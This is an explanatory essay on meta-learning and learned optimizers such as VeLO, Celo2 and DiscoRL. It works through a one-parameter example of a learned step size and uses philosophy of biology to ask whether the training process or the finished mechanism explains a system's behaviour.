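# Which Level of a Learning-to-Learn System Explains Its Behavior, and Whether the Chain of Origins Ends

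## Learning processes inside learning processes

Learning to learn, or meta-learning, is a branch of machine learning in which one learning process shapes another. An ordinary system gets better at a task by working through examples of it, while a meta-learning system works through many tasks and gets better at learning new ones. The idea is older than these systems, and Jane Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, traces it to psychology and to an early experiment with monkeys. Every six trials, the monkeys got two new objects, only one of which brought a reward, regardless of its position. The best strategy was to guess on the first trial and use the result to choose correctly on the other five. The monkeys learned this strategy only after many pairs of objects. This much slower learning across pairs enabled them to learn which object in a new pair brought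 the reward from a single trial.

Some AI systems now have the same layered structure. A slow process shapes a learning rule, the rule trains a neural network, and the network may keep adapting while people use it. When such a system behaves oddly, several processes have contributed, and it is not obvious which one to cite as the explanation.

### Gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Training starts from a loss, a score that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again at the new spot, and repeats. With θ for the weights, f for the loss and α for the step size, one step is

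θ ← θ − α∇f(θ)

The gradient gives only the local slope, and the loss may curve away from it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) makes this clear by describing each step, equivalently, as minimizing a straight-line approximation of the loss plus a penalty for moving far. A larger α makes the penalty lighter.

The right step size α depends on how steep the loss is. For one weight θ, suppose the loss is ½hθ², a bowl with its minimum at zero and steepness h. The gradient is hθ, so a step turns θ into (1 − αh)θ. If α equals 1/h, a single step reaches the minimum. If α is smaller, θ approaches it gradually. Between 1/h and 2/h, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it than it began. Above 2/h, each step ends further away, and training diverges. A step size that works in a shallow bowl can therefore make training diverge in a steep one, and the loss of a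 real network is shallow in some directions and steep in others.

### Learning the rule itself

For decades researchers dealt with this by writing better update rules by hand. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, put a trained function g, with parameters φ of its own, where the hand-written rule used to be:

θ ← θ + g(∇f(θ), φ)

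A function like g is a learned optimizer, and the network whose weights it updates is its target network. To judge a setting of φ, one lets the optimizer train on many tasks and averages the final losses. One then adjusts φ to lower that average, again by gradient descent, hence the paper's title. This slow outer process is meta-training, and the numbers it adjusts are meta-parameters. In the 2016 experiments g was a small neural network. Later learned optimizers are far larger, but g can be as simple as a step size. Meta-parameters need not belong to an optimizer. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) lists learning rates, the number of passes through the data and a network's initial weights.

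Language models introduced another kind of learning to learn. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put a few worked examples of a task into the model's input and let it continue with a new case. The model's weights did not change, yet on most tasks its results improved as the number of examples grew. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognizes one it met in training. Such adaptation is now a standard part of how language models work, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describes a shift in emphasis from learning during training toward learning during use.

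### What a level is

A level is one adaptive process in a nested system, identified by what it changes, what signal drives the change, and how often the change happens.

| Level | What it changes | Signal | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | the meta-parameters φ | the losses that training runs reach | once per batch of runs, or stretches of runs |
| Inner training | the weights θ of the target network | the gradient of the loss on one task | at every training step |
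| In-context learning | the network's internal activity | the examples in its input | as the network reads |

Inference means running a trained network on an input while its weights stay fixed. It counts as a level only if something adapts during it. This adaptation is called in-context learning.

These processes sit inside one another like loops in a computer program. To get a gradient, a training step has to run the network on an input and score the output, so every step of inner training contains a pass of the same kind as inference. To get a score for φ, meta-training has to let the optimizer carry out a training run, or at least a stretch of one. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (2019) puts the arrangement in one line, here slightly simplified:

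best φ = argmin over φ of L_val( argmin over θ of L_train(θ, φ) )

"Argmin over θ" means the value of θ that minimizes the expression after it. The inner run minimizes the loss L_train, and the loss L_val determines which φ did best. The outer minimization uses the result of the inner one. The paper also gives the outer loop its own step counter, because the inner loop takes many steps for each outer step.

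The outer loop stops once the optimizer goes into use. Researchers sometimes call this stage meta-testing, and *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) says that φ stays fixed and only θ changes during it. The process that shaped the optimizer is therefore usually over by the time anyone observes it at work, which matters for deciding which level explains its behavior.

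The terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" mean different things in different literatures, so it is safer to identify a level by what it does. Work on learned optimizers, such as *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), calls the run that trains the weights the inner loop. Brown and colleagues call in-context learning the inner loop and gradient training of the weights the outer loop, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) follows their usage.

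One also cannot infer the properties of one level from those of the level next to it. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that an in-context algorithm can differ from the gradient training that produced it in its learning rate, way of updating and built-in biases.

### Nesting is more than a difference in speed

Processes that run at different speeds are not always nested. Behrouz and colleagues sort the parts of a learning system into levels, mainly by how often each part updates. Their definition does not specify whether any level depends on another. In a footnote, they distinguish this usage from classical multi-level optimization, where the problems form a hierarchy.

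Their own designs include both levels that differ only in update speed and levels that are truly nested. In one arrangement, two blocks of weights receive gradients from a common loss, and one block updates less often. If engineers updated the slow block at every step, the result would be ordinary training. In another arrangement, a slow level learns the starting weights of a fast level. The fast level adapts from those weights to its own stretch of data, then resets to them at the end of the stretch. The slow level learns from the results of that adaptation. This second arrangement is truly nested, and its levels cannot be reduced to a single speed, because the starting weights cannot be scored until the fast level has run.

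Wang describes three timescales in the biological case: evolution across generations, learning within a lifetime, and quick adaptation within a single task, such as finding a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. In Wang's account, each slower scale supplies the assumptions that make the faster one efficient, so the scales are strictly nested.

Behrouz and colleagues also argue that the line between training and use has no firm basis, since a model can in principle keep updating some of its weights forever. They may be right about future systems. The three-part description of a level would still apply to such systems, but the term "inference" would fit less well because it assumes fixed weights.

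### An optimizer with one number

All of this fits into an example small enough to solve by hand. Let the learned optimizer have a single meta-parameter φ, which serves as its step size, and let the target network have a single weight θ. The loss is ½hθ², and the update is

θ ← θ − φhθ

For example, the network could multiply an input x by θ, with zero always the right answer. The squared error is then ½x²θ², so h is x². An input of 1 gives a gentle task with h = 1, and an input of 2 gives a steep task with h = 4.

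Every run starts at θ = 1 and takes two steps. Each step multiplies θ by (1 − φh), so the run ends at θ = (1 − φh)² with a loss of ½h(1 − φh)⁴. If the gentle task were the only one, meta-training would settle on φ = 1. For the steep task alone it would settle on φ = 0.25. Either choice reaches the minimum of its own task on the first step and stays there. But one number has to serve both tasks, and meta-training minimizes the sum of the two final losses:

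J(φ) = ½(1 − φ)⁴ + 2(1 − 4φ)⁴

Setting the slope of J to zero gives (1 − φ)³ = 16(4φ − 1)³. Taking cube roots gives 1 − φ ≈ 2.52(4φ − 1), so φ ≈ 0.318.

Meta-training by gradient descent would approach this value in small steps. At φ = 0.1, for example, the slope of J is −8.37, so a meta-step size of 0.01 moves φ to about 0.184. Computing that slope requires a run on each task, so each change to φ takes four inner steps in total.

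Meta-training has no other minimum to get stuck in here. *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the step size of gradient descent is the only meta-parameter and the loss is quadratic, the final loss is a strictly convex function of the step size, with exactly one minimum. The theorem covers this example because the two tasks together amount to one bowl in two dimensions, with a steepness of 1 in one direction and 4 in the other. The theorem assumes a starting point at distance 1 from the minimum, but rescaling the start does not change the best step size. The search therefore found the best step size, 0.318.

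| φ | Gentle task: final θ | Gentle task: final loss | Steep task: final θ | Steep task: final loss | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.158 | 0 | 0 | 0.158 |
| 0.318 | 0.466 | 0.108 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 162 | 162 |

On the gentle task, the finished optimizer takes θ from 1 to 0.682 and then to 0.466. These steps are too small. On the steep task, it takes θ from 1 to −0.271 and then to 0.073. The factor 1 − 4φ is about −0.27, so each step overshoots the minimum.

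The overshoot raises the steep task's loss from zero, its value at φ = 0.25, to 0.011, but lowers the gentle task's loss from 0.158 to 0.108. Some overshoot was certain in advance. At φ = 0.25 the steep task's loss is at the flat bottom of its curve, so a slightly larger φ barely raises it, while the gentle task's loss is still falling. The best φ would therefore be a bit above 0.25 even if meta-training gave the gentle task very little weight.

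The size of the overshoot also depends on the unroll length, the number of inner steps over which the rule is evaluated during meta-training. With one step, the best φ would be about 0.262, and the overshoot would be barely visible. As the runs grow longer, the best φ approaches 0.4, where the factors on the two tasks are 0.6 and −0.6 and both tasks converge at the same rate. The steep task is identical in all these cases, so the difference comes from how long the optimizer runs before it is scored.

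So why does this optimizer overshoot?

### Two kinds of answer

One explanation for the weight changing sign is that φ is 0.318 and h is 4, so 1 − φh is negative. Another is that meta-training had to find one step size for two tasks, and the gentle task raised it above the value that suits the steep one. Both are true, but people who give one sometimes think they have refuted the other.

Biologists have faced the same question. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began flying south on the night of August 25. He gave four causes and called them equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain stimuli, and the screech owl nesting next to it lacked this constitution. The shortening days had made the warbler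 ready to migrate, and a cold air mass passed over that day. Mayr called the bird's physiological state, the day length, and the drop in temperature the proximate causes. He called the winter food shortage and the genetic disposition the ultimate causes, which natural selection had built into the system over thousands of generations.

Mayr held that a complete understanding needs both proximate and ultimate causes. He thought many heated arguments in biology came from one side talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. He illustrated this with a passage from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land, and Loeb countered that feeding thyroid gland to a tadpole makes its legs grow at any age. His discovery helps explain how legs grow, but it isn't evidence against the claim about adaptation.

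MacDougall-Shackleton (2011), in *The levels of analysis revisited*, makes the same point with birdsong. One explanation is that males sing in spring to attract mates, and another is that they sing then because their testosterone is up. Both could be right, or both wrong. He adds that neither kind of explanation outranks the other. Biologists often call Mayr's two kinds of question "levels of analysis", which can be confused with levels in the sense defined above. A level of a learning system is a process, and one can ask either kind of question about any process.

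An origin explanation of a learning system's behavior, which philosophers call etiological, cites the process that produced the system. A mechanism explanation, which they call constitutive, cites the system's present parts and how they work. In the example, the sign of 1 − 4φ is part of the mechanism explanation, and the compromise between two tasks is part of the origin explanation.

The analogy with biology is inexact. Natural selection, as Mayr insists, has no purpose, whereas meta-training has an objective that somebody wrote down. The answer to what φ = 0.318 was selected for is therefore a formula.

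Mayr's own bird examples illustrate the other mismatch, which is more awkward. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species and still seeks out cowbirds, though it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose accepts the first moving thing it can follow as its parent. Evolution gave the cowbird a definite image, but gave the goose only the capacity to acquire one. If a gosling follows a farmer, the explanation includes both selection over many generations and one episode shortly after hatching. On the usual reading, which MacDougall-Shackleton shares, that episode is a proximate cause because it occurred within the animal's life. But it is also part of the gosling's history, since it ended before the behavior being explained.

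Each middle level of a nested learning system is both an origin and a mechanism. Inner training is the origin of a trained network's weights, and it is also the learned optimizer's mechanism in operation. Which one it counts as depends on whether one is trying to explain the final θ or the rule that updated it. Biologists also doubt that Mayr's distinction is always clean. *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, written half a century after Mayr's account, finds it still widely accepted, with both good and bad consequences.

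Two questions remain. The first is which process in a system of nested learning processes explains something the system does, such as overshooting a minimum. It could be the meta-training, the finished rule, the learning during the run, or none of them more than the others. The second is whether tracing each process back to the one that produced it ever reaches an end. Every explanation by origin cites a process that must also have come from somewhere. For example, someone chose those two tasks and stopped the runs at two steps.

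## How learned optimizers are built and trained

The optimizer in the worked example consists of a single step size. Learned optimizers meant for real use have a small neural network instead, and a memory of earlier steps.

### The general form

With s for the memory, one step is

(θ, s) ← f(θ, ∇L(θ), s; φ)

The function f takes the current weights, the gradient and the memory, and returns new weights and a new memory. It can also use other information about the run, such as the current loss or how far training has progressed (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025, *Celo*).

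The memory mostly holds running averages of past gradients, which f updates by a rule such as

m ← βm + (1 − β)∇L(θ)

With β at 0.9, the newest gradient gets a weight of 0.1 in the average, the one before it 0.09, and so on. Hand-written optimizers keep such averages too. Adam, the usual baseline in this field, keeps one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This makes step sizes more similar across parameters with large and small gradients.

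In a learned optimizer, meta-training decides what to do with the averages. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *CELO2*, describe a much-used design in which a network with only 197 parameters takes 39 input features for each weight and returns a direction d and a magnitude m. The update is

θ ← θ − λ₁ d e^(λ₂m)

where both λs are 0.001, a value low enough to keep meta-training stable. The same 197 numbers serve every weight of the target network, so the optimizer can train a network of any size.

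The worked example scored φ by the loss at the end of the run. Many researchers add up the loss over the whole run instead. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, write the meta-loss as

J(φ) = average over tasks of [L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + … + L(θ_N)]

where N is the unroll length. The choice matters even in the small example. If the score counts the loss after both steps, the best φ falls from 0.318 to about 0.273, and the factor 1 − 4φ goes from −0.27 to −0.09. The optimizer still overshoots on the steep task, but by a third as much, although the tasks and the length of the runs are the same.

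### Getting a gradient for φ

Meta-training requires finding how J changes with φ. One method treats the whole run as a single computation and uses backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) gives the resulting formula. A change in φ at an early step affects the final loss through every later step, so the formula contains a long product of derivatives, one for each step in between.

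In the worked example each of these derivatives is 1 − φh, which on the steep task is −0.8 when φ is 0.45 and −1.2 when φ is 0.55. The difference does no harm over two steps. Over 100 steps, the slope of the final loss with respect to φ is about 10⁻¹⁶ at the first setting and about 10¹⁹ at the second, so gradient descent would barely move φ from the first and would throw it far out of range from the second. Wang, Yuan and colleagues proved that the loss still has just one minimum, but the slope is useless for finding it.

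The problem is worse for real target networks, which have millions of weights and losses more complicated than a simple bowl. Huang and colleagues point out that errors accumulate during a run, so the later parts are the most likely to diverge, and that the large gradients from those parts can disrupt meta-training for some time afterward.

The other method, evolution strategies, avoids differentiating through the run. It nudges φ by a random amount ε, does one run with φ + ε and one with φ − ε, and compares the scores. With n nudges of typical size σ, the estimate is

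∇J(φ) ≈ (1 / 2nσ²) Σ ε [J(φ + ε) − J(φ − ε)]

In the worked example, the score is 0.678 at φ = 0.09 and 0.510 at φ = 0.11. The estimated slope at φ = 0.1 is therefore about −8.40, close to the exact slope of −8.37. The formula estimates the slope of a smoothed J, which averages J over values near φ. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) counts this smoothing as an advantage, because a training run can be extremely sensitive to the value of φ.

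The method takes a lot of computation. When φ consists of thousands of numbers, one random nudge provides little information about any of them, so each estimate takes many runs. A variant called persistent evolution strategies reduces the computation by cutting a run into segments of, say, 50 steps and updating φ after each one. It carries the weights, the memory and the sum of past nudges into the next segment. Without that sum, the estimate would leave out the delayed effects of earlier nudges, and training would favor rules that do well only in the short term.

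### VeLO

Learned optimizers are older than deep learning. Metz and colleagues trace them to work from 1992 that learned simple update rules for simple networks. Andrychowicz and colleagues revived the idea in 2016 with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, and meta-trained it by backpropagation through the training run. In 2017 Wichrowska and colleagues added a hierarchy, in which some parts of the optimizer work on single weights and others on groups of weights, and meta-trained it on a large set of synthetic tasks. In 2020 Metz and others moved to more realistic tasks. VeLO, short for versatile learned optimizer, followed in 2022 with about a hundred times the computation and a thousand times as many tasks.

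VeLO has two tiers. The lower tier is a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units each, that computes the update for a single weight. The upper tier is a recurrent network with 512 units. A separate copy handles each tensor (a block of weights, such as a layer's weight matrix). Its inputs summarize the tensor's recent gradients, how the loss has changed, and the fraction of the run completed, and its output sets the weights of the tiny network. Each tensor therefore gets its own update rule, which can change during the run. The copies also share a signal.

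No ready-made collection of training tasks existed, so Metz and colleagues wrote a program to generate them. It picks a type of model (such as an image classifier, a language model or another learned optimizer) and then a dataset, a size and other details. A simple image classifier has up to four layers of 8 to 128 units and takes images 4 to 32 pixels wide. The program also distorts some tasks, for example by delivering the gradients several steps late. A separate network predicts how long each task would take, and the program discards most of the slow ones. This was necessary to save time, but it meant that VeLO was trained on very few large models.

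Meta-training used evolution strategies to estimate gradients from complete training runs. It scored each run by its final training loss, which led to lower final losses than scoring by the average loss over the run. Adam then applied the estimated gradients to φ, so a hand-written optimizer trained the learned one. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 Google TPUs, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

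Different tasks produce gradients of very different sizes, so Metz and colleagues rescaled each task's gradient to length one before averaging. This worked better than the alternatives they tried, but they note that it leaves meta-training without a well-defined objective. With this rescaling, the result in the worked example would depend on where φ starts. Between φ = 0.25 and φ = 1, the gentle task pulls φ up and the steep task pulls it down, and if both pulls have length one, they cancel everywhere in that range. From a start at 0.1, φ would climb to about 0.25 and stay there. From a start at 1.2, it would stop at about 1, where the steep task's loss is 162. This example is extreme because the optimizer has only one meta-parameter, while VeLO has a great many and a constantly changing supply of tasks. Still, there is no formula for what VeLO was selected for, as there is for φ = 0.318.

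Metz and colleagues also changed VeLO's meta-training as it went along. They began with the smallest tasks and switched to larger ones after about 17 days, when they saw signs of overfitting. When some evaluation tasks began to diverge, they went back to an earlier copy of φ and doubled the batch size. The meta-training they discarded affected the finished φ only by prompting the decision to discard it. Later they found that VeLO did badly on long runs, so they raised the longest run from 20,000 steps to 200,000. They call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated".

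| Level in VeLO | What changes | Signal | Number of steps | Fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' adjustments | task sizes, batch size, longest run | results on evaluation tasks | three changes of phase | everything |
| Meta-training | φ, in both tiers | final training losses of runs with nudged φ | one update per 41,000 to 131,000 tasks, for about four weeks | the score, the task generator, Adam as outer optimizer |
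| Inner training | θ | gradients and losses on one task | 200 to 20,000, later up to 200,000 | the task's loss, the form of the update |
| Optimizer's memory | running averages, state of the recurrent network | the same gradients and losses | one per inner step | what to average, and over what span |

The first row fits the definition of a level, though nobody programmed it. The last row resembles in-context learning, because VeLO adapts during a run while φ stays fixed. The target network's inner training is therefore one long stretch of inference for the optimizer.

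### How well VeLO works

Metz and colleagues built VeLOdrome, a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks, and used VeLO to train a model on each for 10,000 steps with no tuning. They counted how many steps Adam, with its learning rate tuned for each task, needed to reach the same loss. Adam needed more steps on all 83 tasks, more than four times as many on about half, and more than 16 times as many on over 14%. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a relative of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks, even after a search through 1,000 NAdamW settings for each task. However, the benchmark tasks resemble those used in meta-training, and counting steps favors VeLO because each of its steps takes longer than an Adam step.

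VeLO also showed behavior that nobody had programmed into it. Its steps grew quickly at the start of a run and shrank gradually later on, and the loss dropped sharply just before the end. Metz and colleagues attribute these changes in step size entirely to meta-training. That seems a little too strong, because the researchers gave VeLO the fraction of the run completed as an input and scored it only on the final loss. Together, those choices favor an optimizer that delays its gains until the end of the run.

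VeLO failed mostly outside the range of its meta-training tasks. It fell behind tuned optimizers on models above roughly 500 million parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-written optimizer. On a network that predicts material properties, it was far better than the tuned alternative up to about 150,000 steps, but from 200,000 steps on, its results got worse even in absolute terms. It struggled to continue a run past the planned end, because every run in meta-training had started from random weights. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

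Rezk and colleagues then independently tested VeLO against five hand-written optimizers with default settings, on four larger workloads from a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one workload, which involves predictions about molecules. In the tests by Metz and colleagues, that was the only MLCommons workload on which VeLO lost to tuned Adam, so the two evaluations disagree about where it is weak. Rezk and colleagues also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user has to state the length of the run in advance. VeLO reached the training target on a recommendation workload only when the stated length was 75% of the available time, and on the molecule workload only when it was 100%. They also concluded that VeLO is not faster than its competitors.

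They did not repeat the 83 small tasks, so those results stand. But using 4,000 TPU-months is justified only if the optimizer helps with work that people want done, and their test is better evidence on that question than VeLOdrome.

### Celo and Celo2

Later researchers reduced the compute needed by leaving less for the optimizer to learn. Celo still uses a tiny network to compute each weight's update, but the same network serves every layer. It replaces VeLO's upper tier with a scheduler, a recurrent network that outputs one number per step, and multiplies all the updates by that number.

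Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo on four tasks, in which a network with one hidden layer of 32 units classifies images of 8 by 8 pixels. To add variety, they rescaled the target network's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000 in each run. This changes the network's gradients but not its initial output. In the worked example, a factor of 2 turns the gentle task into the steep one, with a starting point of 0.5 instead of 1.

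The order of training made a large difference. Moudgil and colleagues first trained the update rule, then froze it while they trained the scheduler. They scored the results by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half, on a scale where 1 matches the final loss of the best Adam run. Training in two stages scored 1.20, while training both parts at once scored 0.89 because the optimizer overfitted to its four tasks. The two optimizers have the same design, so the gap is due only to their training history.

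Celo's meta-training took 24 GPU-hours. On 17 unseen tasks, including small language models, Celo reached Adam's final loss 1.86 times as fast as Adam did, by the same kind of average. The comparison with other learned optimizers used a reduced version of VeLO that Moudgil and colleagues had meta-trained on the same four tasks as Celo. The later Celo2 paper reports that methods meta-trained with little compute, like Celo, performed somewhat worse than the full VeLO.

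Celo2 has no scheduler, so the user sets the step size. It also rescales each update to a standard size, so the network determines only the direction. It borrows orthogonalization from Muon, a recent hand-written optimizer. This procedure evens out an update matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it. Celo2 uses AdamW, a common variant of Adam, for some of the weights, such as biases. Meta-training on the same four image tasks took 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months come to about 2.9 million chip-hours, which is several hundred thousand times as many, although the chips differ.

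The rule nevertheless generalized far beyond its meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the tasks used in meta-training, and Celo2 outperformed well-tuned AdamW. It also trained an image model for 50,000 steps, although meta-training runs had lasted at most 2,000.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the learned part. Moudgil and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters using Muon and a version of Celo2 that differs only in orthogonalizing the output of its learned network instead of a running average of the gradient. The final losses were 3.35636 for Muon and 3.35588 for Celo2. Nearly all of the performance at that size therefore came from parts that people had designed. In a simpler version of Celo2, the learned rule also trained this model stably without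 orthogonalization, though less well.

People still do some of the tuning. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user, and the best value was 0.000464 for a model with 30 million parameters and 0.00002 for one with 1.3 billion. In the worked example, by contrast, the step size is the only thing the optimizer learns.

Huang and colleagues have since improved the meta-training of Celo2 with a procedure that takes less than seven GPU-hours. Some runs resume from a saved point in an earlier run, so that the optimizer is trained more on the late stages of training. The optimizer is also trained to imitate Muon at first, then gradually shifts to lowering the loss with its own updates. It beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it did much better than the original Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss. An origin explanation of this optimizer's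 behavior would have to include Muon and, in turn, the people who designed it.

Long training runs no longer seem to be the barrier they were for VeLO. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports an optimizer that was meta-trained on only 160 steps and still worked on language tasks of 100,000 steps.

### DiscoRL

All these optimizers start from a loss that someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards, but the rewards don't show which action would have been right. The algorithm has to turn them into a training target. DQN, a hand-written algorithm, trains estimates of future reward, and its target for each estimate is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state.

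DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, learns what the loss should be and leaves the weight updates to a hand-written optimizer, whereas VeLO is given the loss and learns how to update the weights. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their article in *Nature*, describe the learned rule as a neural network that they call the meta-network. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, explains that its inputs are the agent's actions, rewards and predictions. Its outputs are targets for the agent, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced. A gradient step then moves the agent's outputs toward these targets. Gaspard's experiments with the published rule use Adam for this step.

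A DiscoRL agent makes some predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. Meta-training determines what they are for, whereas in DQN a person decided that the network should predict future reward. Oh and colleagues found that some of these DiscoRL predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's future choices would be.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a random learning rule. Many agents learn with it in parallel, each in its own environment. Meta-training estimates how well the agents do and differentiates through their updates to find how changing the meta-network would have improved their rewards. VeLO's designers avoided this backpropagation through learning. Oh and colleagues list several techniques they needed to handle the computation.

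| Level in DiscoRL | What changes | Signal | Number of steps | Fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | weights of the meta-network | effect of those weights on the agents' rewards | about 600 million per game for the best Atari rule | the games and their rewards, the agents' lifetimes |
| Agent's learning | weights of the agent | targets from the meta-network | 20, 50, 100 or 200 million per agent | the agent's design, the optimizer that moves it toward the targets |

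The steps here are game steps, and each weight update uses many of them. At 600 million steps per game, 57 Atari games come to about 34 billion steps.

Oh and colleagues named that rule Disco57, after the 57 Atari games on which it was developed. Its interquartile mean score on those games was 13.86, better than any earlier hand-designed rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). By the usual convention for Atari, a score of 1 is the level of a human player. The agents in this test started from scratch, but the rule had developed on the same games, so the score measures how well meta-training achieved its aim and is little evidence of how the rule would perform on new games.

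Better evidence of generality comes from environments not used in meta-training. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the meta-training set and trained a second rule, Disco103, on 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had encountered, and report that DiscoRL matches or beats leading algorithms on a number of demanding benchmarks. Later work applies Disco103 to settings less like its training environments. Gaspard tests it on tasks with small inputs, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) applies it to groups of agents.

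Oh and colleagues say that the rule was learned automatically rather than crafted by hand, which is true of the meta-network's weights. But the score in each game was the signal that shaped those weights, and the designers of the Atari games had chosen the scoring decades earlier for human players.

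## The view that the outermost training process explains behavior

On one view, a learning system behaves as it does because the process that shaped it rewarded that behavior. The game scores that shaped Disco57 would therefore explain more about it than anything inside the finished rule. Anything closer to the behavior, such as the value of φ in the worked example, came out of the training process and needs explaining too.

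The example supports this view well. If meta-training leaves out the gentle task, φ settles at 0.25 and the overshoot disappears, even though the steep task and the form of the update stay the same.

The amount of overshoot also follows from the mix of tasks. If the gentle task's loss gets a weight of w in the sum, the best φ satisfies

w(1 − φ)³ = 16(4φ − 1)³

With w = 1, each step on the steep task overshoots by 27% of the remaining distance. With w = 0.001, it still overshoots by 3%, because the overshoot scales roughly with the cube root of w. Someone who examined only the finished optimizer could measure the 3% overshoot but could not tell from the number φ which task caused it.

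Origin explanations also seem to account for how well a system fits its surroundings, which mechanism explanations leave out. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, gives the example of a chameleon. One could know everything about how it grows a long, sticky tongue and still be amazed when it crawls out of its egg, climbs a tree and catches an insect. Similarly, one could trace every multiplication in VeLO and still wonder why its loss drops just before the end of a run, unless one knew that meta-training scored it on its final loss.

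### Function and side effect

However, the simple version of the view given above is false of the worked example. The overshoot itself never helped; it was a side effect of a larger step size, which helped on the gentle task.

Philosophers of biology draw the same distinction when they ask what a function is. A heart pumps blood and also makes throbbing sounds, but only pumping is its function. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, explains that this is puzzling because saying the heart is there to pump blood seems to explain the heart by one of its effects, and effects don't come before their causes.

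In 1973, Larry Wright proposed a way to distinguish a thing's function from its side effects. The function of X is Z if "X is there because it does Z" and Z results from X's being there. Hearts exist now because past hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. The sounds hearts make played no part in this, so they are a side effect.

Wright's definition was too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that springs a leak and gives off a gas that knocks out anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, but nobody would call that its function. Many philosophers responded with the selected-effect theory, in which a trait's function is the effect for which selection favored it over alternatives. According to Garson, some version of this theory is probably the most widely held account among philosophers.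 *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism* (Rama 2025) uses a version with four conditions: offspring resemble their parents, individuals differ in whether they have a trait with the effect, those that have it reproduce more, and they do so partly because of the effect.

Meta-training meets these conditions only loosely. The evolution strategies that trained VeLO compared variants of φ, but no variant survived to reproduce. When meta-training uses backpropagation, there are no variants. A strict reader could conclude that φ has no selected function.

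That conclusion seems too strict. The selection requirement was meant to exclude cases like the leak, which persists even though nothing compared it with an alternative. A gradient provides such a comparison, since it measures whether a slightly different φ would score better. In one respect, meta-training explains more than natural selection does. Rama notes that functional explanations in biology usually concern why a trait persists, and that the trait may have first appeared through a mutation that occurred regardless of its usefulness. In gradient-based meta-training, each change to φ occurs because it is expected to lower the loss, so the same process explains why the value of φ arose and why it stayed.

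On this reading, the function of the step size is to lower the summed loss, and the overshoot is a side effect, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps. The origin view can still explain the overshoot, but the explanation has to include both the effect that training selected for and the side effect that came with it.

On a simpler theory, an artifact's functions are the ones its designers intended. This often gives the same answer, because people usually choose the score to match what they want. The unlabeled predictions in DiscoRL are an exception, since no designer decided what they were for. If meta-training kept them because they helped agents learn, then they have a function, and it can only come from the rule's history.

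### Purposes for new tasks

A learned optimizer is useful only on tasks that were not part of its meta-training, and meta-training cannot have favored an update to a network that did not exist yet. Ruth Millikan addressed the corresponding problem in biology in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A chameleon's skin has a mechanism whose function is to match the color of whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a carpet unlike anything its ancestors encountered, its skin may take on a pattern no chameleon has had before. Selection never favored that pattern, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon on this carpet. Millikan called this a derived function because the pattern gets it from the mechanism that produced it.

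The same reasoning applies to the worked example. On a new task with an input of 1.5, so that h is 2.25, the finished optimizer takes θ from 1 to 0.285 and then to 0.081. The final loss is about 0.007, lower than on either meta-training task. No earlier run contained these updates, but they still have the derived function of lowering this task's loss.

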